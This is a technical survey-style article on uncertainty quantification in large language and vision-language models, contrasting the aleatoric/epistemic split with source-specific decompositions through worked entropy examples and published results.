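# Uncertainty from prompts, images and open-ended use in large language and vision-language models

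## The classic split into data and model uncertainty, and what it assumes

In machine learning, uncertainty quantification attaches a number to a prediction to show how far one can rely on it. A program can then use that number to decide whether to hold back a doubtful answer, look something up or ask the user for more detail. Researchers have long divided uncertainty into two parts, one from noise in the data and one from gaps in what the model has learned. They developed this division mainly for systems with narrow tasks, such as sorting images into a fixed list of categories. Language models in everyday use get requests in any wording, often with facts missing and sometimes with a blurred photo attached. Researchers disagree about whether the old division covers these sources of uncertainty.

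A large language model takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of always picking the most probable token. The program can also sample, which means drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A vision-language model works in much the same way but takes images as well as text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training and normally fixed afterwards.

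### Chance and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the data, and researchers usually call it irreducible. For example, nobody can predict whether a fair coin will land heads with better than even odds, however many earlier tosses they have studied. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Someone who speaks no Swahili also has even odds of guessing correctly whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would give them the answer.

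Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give both examples in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a much-cited introduction to the subject. They acknowledge that the distinction may not matter when a system has to answer at once, because then only the total uncertainty counts. The distinction becomes useful when the system can refuse, wait or gather more data, since more data will reduce uncertainty about the Swahili word but not about the coin.

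### The formula

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which the entropy of one variable falls, on average, when another becomes known: I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

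Write x for the input, y for the answer, D for the training data and w for the weights. A finite set of data never pins the weights down completely. Bayesian statistics represents what remains open as a probability distribution over possible weights, the posterior p(w | D). To get an overall prediction, one averages the predictions of all these possible models, giving each model as much say as its probability warrants. The entropy of that average then splits in two:

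H[y | x, D] = E_w H[y | x, w] + I(y; w | x, D)

The left side is the total uncertainty. E_w is an average over the posterior, so the first term on the right is the average entropy that remains once the weights are known. Knowing the weights removes doubt about which model is right, so the formula treats the remaining entropy as aleatoric. The mutual information between answer and weights is the epistemic part. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who credit the measure to 2018 work by Depeweg and colleagues, also describe it as the amount one would learn about the weights from seeing the true answer.

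Their coin example shows that the average prediction alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has an unknown probability of heads, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The best prediction for both is a 0.5 probability of heads. The formula gives the fair coin 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, while the unknown coin has about 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

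The equation follows directly from the chain rule of entropy, as Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, and nobody disputes the mathematics. They take the formula from Gal (2016) and count it among the most influential frameworks in the field. Researchers disagree about whether its two terms actually measure data and model uncertainty, and this disagreement has produced many competing definitions.

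### Estimating it with an ensemble

The posterior over a large network's weights is too complicated to compute exactly, so engineers usually substitute an ensemble. They train several networks from different random starting points and treat them as draws from the posterior. For a given question, the entropy of the members' averaged predictions estimates the total uncertainty, and the average of the members' individual entropies estimates the aleatoric part. Subtracting the second from the first gives the epistemic part. The result cannot be negative, because a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average.

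Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question. One gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model has an entropy of −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits. The remaining 0.531 bits are the epistemic part, which comes from the models' disagreement. If both models give 0.5 instead, the total is still 1 bit, but each model's entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero.

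| Probability of "yes" from each model | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

When both models give 0.9, the epistemic part is zero, even if the right answer is "no" and both models have learned the same mistake. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) builds its analysis on this limitation. It divides a language model's epistemic error into a visible portion, which disagreement in an ensemble reveals, and an invisible portion, which includes the errors that all members share. In the formula, shared ignorance ends up in the aleatoric term because it raises the entropy of every member.

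In their older account, Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish doubt about which model in a chosen family is best from doubt about whether the family contains a good enough model. They argue that the second kind all but disappears for neural networks, since these can approximate almost any function. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues disagree, arguing that language models of practical size still make errors because of their limited capacity, and that comparing networks within one family cannot expose those errors. They measured disagreement between models in 72 comparisons of public models and in 35 settings of small models they trained themselves. Disagreement shrank as models grew, but the part of the epistemic error that disagreement does not reveal shrank faster, so disagreement should reveal a larger share of that error in larger models. The size of that share depends on an estimate of the irreducible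 part of the loss, which they name as the most important limitation of their work.

The other obstacle is the number of extra parameters an ensemble needs. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), a conventional ensemble added 700 per cent to the parameters of a single model. A LoRA ensemble, whose members share one large network and differ only in small trainable add-ons, added about 10 per cent, and the paper's own method added 1 per cent. But members that share most of their training also tend to agree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that two models that separate halfway through training disagree about 63 per cent less than independent models. When only LoRA add-ons differed, disagreement was a further two to four times lower than between full models that branched from the same point. An ensemble with few extra parameters can therefore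 show little epistemic uncertainty simply because its members share so much.

### One model and free text

Most users of a language model have no ensemble, because a deployed model is a single set of weights. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that if the posterior contains only one set of weights, the mutual information is zero, and the formula assigns all the uncertainty to the aleatoric term, even when the real cause is missing knowledge. Image classifiers have the same weakness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photos that a well-known classifier got wrong while assigning 83 per cent to "typewriter keyboard" and 88 per cent to "stone wall". Those percentages do not show how much the training data support them.

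Free text brought a further problem, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways, whereas a classifier chooses among mutually exclusive categories. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these strings is 1.36 bits, which looks like serious doubt. But the first two strings mean the same thing, and merging them leaves 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits.

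Kuhn and colleagues call this second figure semantic entropy. To estimate it, they sample several answers to the same question from one model. A smaller language model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if, given the question, each implies the other. The researchers add up the probabilities within each group and calculate the entropy over the groups. When they labelled 300 answers by hand, the automatic check was right for 92.7 per cent on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another. A later version can count the sampled answers in each group instead of using the model's probabilities, so it also works with models that show only their text.

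Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups, so it reported uncertainty where there was hardly any.

Kuhn and colleagues deliberately left out the mutual information because they wanted a method that works on existing models without modification, and training several large models independently often costs too much. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several attempts to isolate epistemic uncertainty in language models, including an ensemble method by Malinin and Gales that does use mutual information. But it also notes that researchers often measure a language model's uncertainty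 by the entropy of its output alone.

It is not obvious whether semantic entropy measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) use a version of the classic formula made for one given model and find that semantic entropy is the aleatoric term, the entropy of that model's own distribution over meanings. The epistemic term measures how far the predictions of other plausible weights depart from those of the given model. This term does not vanish, but it is very hard to estimate for a network with billions of parameters, and they leave it aside.

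Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors that semantic entropy catches to a lack of knowledge. In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D. The drug has one target, so the right answer does not depend on chance, and in ordinary language the uncertainty is epistemic. In the algebra for a single model, however, it counts as aleatoric, because the spread lies within that model's output. Farquhar and colleagues decline to separate the two kinds, which seems sensible because one cannot tell from a single model's samples whether a spread of answers reflects the world or the model's training.

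### How researchers judge an uncertainty score

A system is calibrated if 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. However, a system that is right on 60 per cent of questions and reports 60 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

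AUROC instead measures how well the scores rank answers. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score would leave this figure unchanged, so a good AUROC doesn't show that the scores are calibrated. Kuhn and colleagues prefer AUROC for free text because checking calibration would require the total probability of all possible wordings of the correct answer.

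By this measure, grouping answers by meaning helped. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biology and school mathematics. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over exact strings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. That method improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in current models. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time, such as a common misconception it has learned. The answers all fall into one group, so the score is low however many are sampled.

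### Four assumptions

The classic formula was built for supervised learning, in which a system learns from inputs paired with their correct outcomes. Applying it to a chatbot carries over four assumptions: the task is fixed, the input is complete, the input's form does not matter, and future inputs resemble past ones. For example, a driver abroad might photograph a parking sign and send it to a vision-language model with the words "Can I park here?"

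A fixed task has one set of possible answers, and the entropy is computed over that set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the two kinds of uncertainty have meaning only relative to a setting, which consists of the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the family of models and the process that generates the data. If the setting changes, they write, "aleatoric may turn into epistemic uncertainty and vice versa". A classifier that sorts signs into "parking allowed" and "parking forbidden" has such a setting by design. The driver's words, however, might call for a yes or no, for the price, or for advice on the risk of a fine. The photo specifies the task even less, since someone could send the same picture to get a translation. When a model's answers vary between a ruling on parking and a translation, their entropy combines uncertainty about the sign with uncertainty about which task was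 requested.

Completeness fails more often, because people leave out what seems obvious to them. The driver has not mentioned the time, the vehicle or a permit, and the photo may cut off the small plate that lists the hours. Suppose the sign forbids parking during the day, and half of the people who send such a photo ask during the day. Without the hour, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for "yes". The formula then gives 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric and supposedly irreducible, but knowing the hour would reduce it to zero. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same effect with a diagram of two classes that overlap on one feature and separate when a second is added. They add that a model with more features needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise.

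Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty in language models with the prompt "What will the temperature be tomorrow?" The weather is partly random, but the prompt also doesn't name a city, and naming one would remove much of the uncertainty. Some methods for language models therefore add clarifications to the prompt before measuring uncertainty.

The driver could also have written "Is parking allowed here?", and the phone could have saved the photo slightly darker or at a lower quality. These changes don't affect the right answer as long as the sign stays legible. But the formula treats each version as a different x with its own total and two parts, and no term measures the gap between versions. Such gaps occur in real systems. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a film review that a trained classifier correctly labelled negative. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie"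 flipped the label to positive.

Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use this effect in a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about music recordings. They listed the same options in four different orders and averaged the results, which raised accuracy from 55.7 to 59.2 per cent. They also treated the four runs as an ensemble and computed the mutual information, but it was worse at ranking the model's errors than the entropy of a single run. Their explanation is that reordering often shifted probability between options without changing the final answer. The mutual information had the form of the classic epistemic term, but it came from the order of the options, since all four runs used the same weights.

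The last assumption, which statistical learning usually takes for granted, is that future inputs come from the same source as the training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a long series of tosses lets one estimate a coin's bias and how uncertain that estimate is, but both become worthless if someone swaps the coin halfway. The driver's city may have changed its parking rules after the model's training ended, or introduced a permit that no earlier question mentioned. The photo may show a new electronic sign, or an old one under snow. Such a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it receives in use is called a distribution shift.

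Ensembles offer some protection here. In the work on singular value ensembles, disagreement was low on familiar inputs and rose sharply under distribution shift. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise found more disagreement between language models on chess games, music notation and formal proofs than on ordinary web text. But an ensemble helps only if its members respond differently to the unfamiliar input. Two models that both learned the old parking rules can agree on an outdated answer, and the formula will then give an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

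## The view that the two classic kinds are enough

Defenders of the classic split reply that it already covers requests like the driver's, as long as x in the formula stands for whatever the model receives. A vague question, an odd phrasing and a dark photo are then all values of x. Each has a true distribution of right answers, p(y | x), taken over everyone who might send that input, and the model has its own distribution, q(y | x). Spread in p is aleatoric uncertainty, and any difference between q and p is epistemic uncertainty.

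If the driver leaves out the hour, p is spread over more than one answer, because the right answer differs between people who send the same words and photo. A photo too dark for anyone to read has the same effect. But when the sign is legible and the request is complete, p is concentrated on one answer. If the model is still uncertain, or its answer changes when the driver rephrases the question, the cause is a flaw in what the model has learned.

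### Two terms and no remainder

A standard identity supports this argument. Researchers often score a probabilistic prediction by its log loss, −log₂ q(y | x), which is large when the model gave the right answer a low probability. Averaged over the true distribution, the loss splits into two terms:

E_p[−log₂ q(y | x)] = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the lowest expected loss any model can reach. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with q when p is true, and it is zero only if q equals p. Alamri and colleagues credit Kull and Flach (2015) with reading the entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the divergence as epistemic uncertainty. Because these two terms add up to the whole expected loss, this reading leaves no part of it for a third kind.

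Suppose the driver omits the hour, so that p is 0.5 for "yes", and the model says "yes" with probability 0.9. The expected loss is 1.74 bits. One bit is aleatoric, and the other 0.74 are epistemic because the model is more confident than the request justifies. Now suppose the driver gives the hour and parking is forbidden. The model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 when the question is "Can I park here?" and 0.7 when it is "Is parking allowed here?" The losses are 0.15 and 0.51 bits, all epistemic. Two wordings with the same meaning have the same p, so a model that gives them different probabilities must be wrong about at least one. On this account, wording sensitivity needs no separate term because it is already counted as epistemic uncertainty.

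Nobody knows p for an open-ended request, so the ensemble formula has to use the models' own predictions. Ignorance shared by all the models therefore ends up in the formula's aleatoric term, although the identity would count it as epistemic. The identity shows that two concepts can cover every source of expected loss, but it doesn't provide a way to measure them.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) supports keeping to two kinds by separating the sources of uncertainty from its nature. Physicists sort errors into statistical ones, which shrink as measurements accumulate, and systematic ones, such as those from a badly adjusted instrument. The paper treats these as sources, whereas "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe the nature of the uncertainty. Confusing the two leads to mistakes. For example, the error bar on the estimated rate of a random process is epistemic, because more data would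 shrink it, but people sometimes call it aleatoric because the process is random. Defenders of the two-kind view can apply the same distinction to prompts and images. Wording, omissions and blur are sources of uncertainty, and listing more sources doesn't by itself create a new kind.

### The 2026 defence

Sale, Kotelevskii, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) defend the split in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. They respond to critics such as Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use two words for more than two concepts.

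According to Alamri and colleagues, the defence depends on defining the split relative to a stated modelling setup, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman already did. The setup determines what may change, such as the amount of data, the input features or the family of models. Uncertainty that these changes can remove is reducible in that setup. Sale and colleagues conclude that the alleged failures of the split are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

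Some of the known failures fit this diagnosis well. For example, the ensemble formula tends to give lower and lower values for epistemic uncertainty as models become more capable. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, traced part of this decline to arithmetic. With a finite ensemble, many combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible whatever the members predict, and when confidence is high, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part.

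For example, suppose two models give "yes" an average probability of 0.9. Since no probability exceeds 1, the furthest apart they can be is 1.0 and 0.8. The total uncertainty is 0.469 bits, of which at most 0.108 are epistemic. With ten models, nine could give "yes" a probability of 1 and one a probability of 0. The average is still 0.9, but all 0.469 bits are now epistemic. This fits Christensen and colleagues' finding that larger ensembles ease the problem. The limit comes from the estimator, so someone can accept it and still keep both concepts.

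A 2023 paper by Wimmer, Sale, Hüllermeier and colleagues raises another objection to the formula. It gives the coin of unknown bias from the earlier example 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, but gives 1 bit to a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Wimmer and colleagues hold that treating every bias as equally likely represents complete ignorance and should get the highest score. Alamri and colleagues reply that the ranking follows from the choice of log loss and is not in itself a defect. They seem right about this example, because one toss is enough to identify the second coin but gives little information about the bias of the first. Both sides assume that epistemic uncertainty exists and disagree about how to measure it.

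Researchers have also replaced the formula while keeping the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies a variance-based alternative to language models, with an approximation that makes the epistemic part practical to compute. It then divides the aleatoric part into two sub-types, so finer distinctions can fit within the old categories.

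A simple experiment supports the idea that whether uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the setup. Alamri and colleagues built a classification task in which they knew the true probabilities and the boundary between the two classes was curved. Networks with only one or two hidden units could not fit the curve, and they stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted even with 20,000 training examples. Since more data did not help, an observer would have attributed the excess to noise. Wider networks removed it, so it counts as irreducible only if the setup rules out a larger network.

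Treating the distinction as relative has a drawback, though, which *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes precise. The paper constructs a case in which the answer depends entirely on a hidden fact that the kind of data the system meets in deployment never reveals. Suppose a town has introduced a new permit that no question or photo in the training data mentions, and one call to the town hall would settle what it allows. In the paper's case, the mutual information between the answer and the hidden fact stays at 1 bit however much of the usual data one adds. A single observation of a different type removes the uncertainty, so it is not due to chance, but more training data will not reduce it.

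The paper proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined both as the mutual information and as the part that vanishes with more training data. Defenders of the two-kind view can accept this theorem if they treat reducibility as relative to the setup, because the setup can specify what kind of data is available. But they have to give up the textbook description of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove.

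### Varying the question instead of the model

The best-known attempt to apply the split to ambiguous prompts is *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which adopts the definitions above. In the paper, a question such as "Who is the president of this country?" has high aleatoric uncertainty because even a model with complete knowledge of politics could not answer it confidently. "What is 2+3?" has no aleatoric uncertainty, so any uncertainty about the answer is epistemic.

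Hou and colleagues first tried to build an ensemble with little compute by changing the in-context examples, which are sample questions and answers placed in the prompt before the real question. They used five different sets of examples as the ensemble members and applied the ordinary formula. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty did not distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, averaging 0.13 for both. They explain that swapping examples does not amount to drawing new weights from the posterior, so the formula's interpretation no longer holds.

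Their own method leaves the weights alone and changes the question. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes a set of clarifications, each a short text that fixes one reading of the input, such as "This country refers to the US."
2. The model under test answers the original question with each clarification attached. Ten samples per version give an estimate of the probability of each answer, after a language model has grouped answers with the same meaning.
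3. The program averages these distributions into one.
4. It splits the entropy of the average into disagreement between clarifications and the average entropy that remains within each.

With c for the clarification, the last step is

H[q(y | x)] = I(y; c | x) + E_c H[q(y | x, c)]

This has the same form as the ensemble formula, with clarifications in place of weights, but the labels are swapped. Disagreement is now aleatoric, and the remainder is epistemic.

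The reason is that each procedure is meant to remove a different kind of uncertainty from its members. Training pushes every network in an ensemble towards the true distribution. If it succeeds, the networks agree, and the uncertainty they still share comes from the spread in the data. Clarification removes ambiguity from the question. The clarified versions of an ambiguous question get different answers, while those of a clear question agree. Any doubt that remains once the reading is fixed reflects what the model doesn't know.

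The driver's request in this example omits the hour. A model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 if told that it is daytime and 0.9 if told that it is night. Two disagreeing models gave the same probabilities in the earlier ensemble example, and the arithmetic is identical.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Disagreement, 0.531 bits | Average entropy, 0.469 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The question | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
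| The clarification | The weights | Aleatoric | Epistemic |

The second label in the bottom row depends on a strong assumption, which Hou and colleagues state, that ambiguity in the input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. "Will this fair coin land heads?" is already clear, so clarifying it changes nothing, and the method would count the full bit of uncertainty as epistemic. The result would be similar if a model asked to name any city in France sometimes answered Paris and sometimes Lyon, although both answers are correct. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder they label epistemic doesn't match the traditional meaning of that term, and they concentrate on the aleatoric part.

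### How well it found ambiguous questions

Hou and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the figures are of historical interest. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. AUROC here is the chance that a random ambiguous question scores higher than a random clear one. Disagreement between clarifications written by GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.717. Semantic entropy (0.549), asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous (0.550), and the ensemble over in-context examples (0.536) were all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

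The other test, AmbigInst, used instructions that the researchers deliberately made ambiguous with ChatGPT's help. The method scored 0.813, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy.

The quality of the clarifications limited performance. When the researchers used the clarifications supplied with the two datasets instead, AUROC rose to 0.898 on AmbigQA and 0.967 on AmbigInst. Ambiguity in real questions is often subtle, and some of it only becomes apparent after reading an encyclopedia article. If the clarifying model misses a reading, the aleatoric term omits the disagreement that reading would have caused. Too many clarifications inflate the term. In theory a clear question should score near zero, but clear AmbigQA questions averaged 0.28, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones.

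The formula also does not check that a clarification resolves any ambiguity. To test separately whether total uncertainty predicts mistakes, Hou and colleagues had the model rephrase the questions and used the rephrasings as the clarification set. This is harmless as long as only the total matters. If they had split the total, however, disagreement between rephrasings would have counted as aleatoric uncertainty, even though sensitivity to wording is a fault of the model on the two-kinds view.

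### Measuring degrees of similarity

Grouping answers by meaning treats any two answers as either the same or different. For a question about temperature, "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" count as three separate answers, even though "extremely high" is closer to "somewhat high" than to "moderate". *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clarifications but replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. Hüllermeier is also a co-author of this paper.

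GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications, and the model under test gives ten answers to each. A separate model turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A formula then gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, and these similarities form a square matrix. Once the matrix is divided by the number of answers, its eigenvalues (a set of numbers computed from the matrix) are never negative and add up to 1, so their entropy can be calculated as if they were probabilities. In physics, this is called the von Neumann entropy.

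For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers give eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and an entropy of 0 bits, while unrelated answers give 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.469 bits, whereas grouping could only give 0 or 1 bit.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the matrix for all the answers. The epistemic part is the average entropy of the separate matrices for each clarification, and the aleatoric part is the difference between the two. Walha and colleagues prove that a split like this exists for any concave measure of uncertainty and any conditioning variable. A measure is concave if a mixture scores at least as high as its components do on average. The two parts therefore add up to the total, but which one is called epistemic and which aleatoric depends on the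 choice to vary clarifications rather than weights.

One of their examples is the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could refer to a team or a player. If every answer under the first reading is the New York Yankees and every answer under the second is Yogi Berra, the epistemic part is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. The epistemic part would also be zero if the model gave the same wrong player every time, so the method, like semantic entropy, fails to detect consistent errors.

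The results for finding ambiguous inputs, again as AUROC, were as follows.

| Test and model | Semantic entropy | Hou and colleagues | Walha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| AmbigQA, LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| AmbigInst, Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| AmbigInst, LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.697 | 0.860 |

The gains are large on the artificial instructions but smaller on real questions. With LLaMA 4 Maverick, the improvement there over the older method is 0.009 on a sample of 200, which could easily be chance. Degrees of similarity were not enough on their own. A method that used them without clarifications scored 0.759 on AmbigInst with Phi-4 but fell slightly below 0.5 on AmbigQA with both models. The spectral method also needs up to 100 answers per question, while semantic entropy used ten.

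Walha and colleagues tested the aleatoric part against ambiguity and the total against wrong answers, but did not test the epistemic part by itself. Their evidence supports the claim that disagreement between clarifications tracks ambiguity, at least when the ambiguity is plain, but does not show whether the epistemic part measures missing knowledge.

### If asking helps, is it irreducible?

Hou and colleagues call uncertainty from ambiguity "irreducible no matter how well a model learns", but they also propose a way to reduce it. When aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system would tell the user that the question is ambiguous and offer clarifications to choose from. In their experiments, aleatoric uncertainty dropped sharply once they had clarified the input. Critics can fairly ask in what sense this uncertainty is irreducible if a single reply from the user removes it.

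Defenders of this view answer that asking for clarification changes x. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to a particular input, and the request with the hour added is a different input with its own p. The request without the hour still has its full bit of uncertainty, but the driver no longer sends it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds together, makes the more general argument that measuring additional features and adding them to x reformulates the problem. A user's clarification is one such feature.

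The reply is consistent and saves the definition, but the word "irreducible" loses much of its practical use. The mutual information I(y; c | x) is by definition the model's own estimate of how much uncertainty a clarification would remove on average, which is 0.531 bits for the driver's request. The method therefore labels as aleatoric exactly the part of the uncertainty that asking can reduce. The uncertainty about the fair coin falls in the remainder, which the method labels epistemic, even though no user can say anything to reduce it.

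Defenders can respond using Sale and colleagues' principle, since a developer can include the option of asking in the setup. The missing hour is then information the system can obtain, so by the same principle its absence may count as epistemic. Some researchers propose to label all ambiguity this way. Defenders can treat x as fixed and call the driver's omission aleatoric, or allow information to be added to x and call the omission reducible. Either choice is coherent, but a chatbot that receives only the label "aleatoric" still cannot determine whether to ask the driver for the time.

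## The view that each source needs its own term

The label "aleatoric" does not show what would reduce the uncertainty, so some researchers want to name each part after its source, such as the wording of a prompt, a missing fact or the random choice of tokens. They have good reason to distrust the old labels, because some researchers have labelled a calculation "aleatoric" and others have labelled the same calculation "epistemic".

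Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, varied the in-context examples in prompts for text classification. They called the disagreement between predictions from different sets of examples aleatoric, because the examples are data. They called the remaining entropy epistemic, because they attributed it to the model and its settings. Hou and colleagues also varied in-context examples, in an attempt they later gave up, but they treated each set as a stand-in for a different model, which made the disagreement epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects to Ling and colleagues' labels because a better choice of examples would reduce the disagreement. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) splits uncertainty in a similar way using paraphrases, and labels the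 disagreement epistemic.

| What varies | Who varies it | Disagreement | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Classic ensemble | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| In-context examples | Hou and colleagues | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| In-context examples | Ling and colleagues | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Clarifications | Hou and colleagues | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Paraphrases | *Mapping from Meaning* | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

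Yang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models*, keep the calculation but drop the labels. When the wording is varied, they call the resulting disagreement uncertainty contributed by wording. Their practical aim is to predict errors better. Models are often confidently wrong, so total uncertainty is a poor guide to their errors, and one part of it may be a better guide.

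### One term for each factor

The main example for this view is a picture of two objects with the question "Which object is bigger?" A more specific question can identify the objects by colour ("Is the green object bigger than the blue one?"), position or shape, and each of these questions can be worded in several ways. The named attribute and the wording are two factors, meaning things that vary between versions of the same request.

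Write a for the attribute, r for the wording and y for the object the model picks. "The green one" and "the one on the left" count as the same answer if they refer to the same object. The weights stay fixed, so the formulas below leave them out. By the definition of mutual information,

H[y | x] = I(y; a | x) + E_a H[y | x, a]

The first term on the right is the attribute's share. The second is what remains, and the same step splits it again:

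E_a H[y | x, a] = I(y; r | x, a) + E_a,r H[y | x, a, r]

Putting the second line into the first gives one term for the attribute, one for the wording and a remainder:

H[y | x] = I(y; a | x) + I(y; r | x, a) + E_a,r H[y | x, a, r]

This is the chain rule, and it works for any number of factors. Each new factor accounts for a share of the uncertainty that the earlier ones left unexplained. A share is never negative, and it is zero if the factor makes no difference to the answers once the earlier factors are known.

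The classic split is the version in which the weights are the only factor. The chain rule splits the entropy given the training data into I(y; w | x, D) plus the average entropy for known weights, which is the ensemble formula. If the weights are fixed and clarifications are the only factor, the chain rule gives Hou and colleagues' formula. A split could include both weights and wording, but it would require an ensemble.

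Varying a factor can expose errors that repeated sampling misses. Suppose a model always picks the left object when the question names colours and the right one when it names positions. Repeating either question gives the same answer every time, so semantic entropy is zero for each. Across the two versions, total entropy is 1 bit, all of it from the attribute the question names. The objects in the picture have not changed, so one of the two answers must be wrong. Varying the attribute would not expose a mistake that the model makes in both versions.

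### The shares depend on the order

The chain rule takes the factors in sequence, and the sequence affects the result. Suppose a model answers "left" with the following probabilities.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Question names colours | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Question names positions | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The average over all four questions is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The colour questions average 0.9 (0.469 bits) and the position questions average 0.3 (0.881 bits), so knowing the attribute leaves 0.675 bits on average. If we account for the attribute first, its share is therefore 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296 bits. Knowing the wording as well leaves 0.602 bits, the average entropy of the four separate questions, so the wording's share is 0.675 − 0.602 = 0.073 bits.

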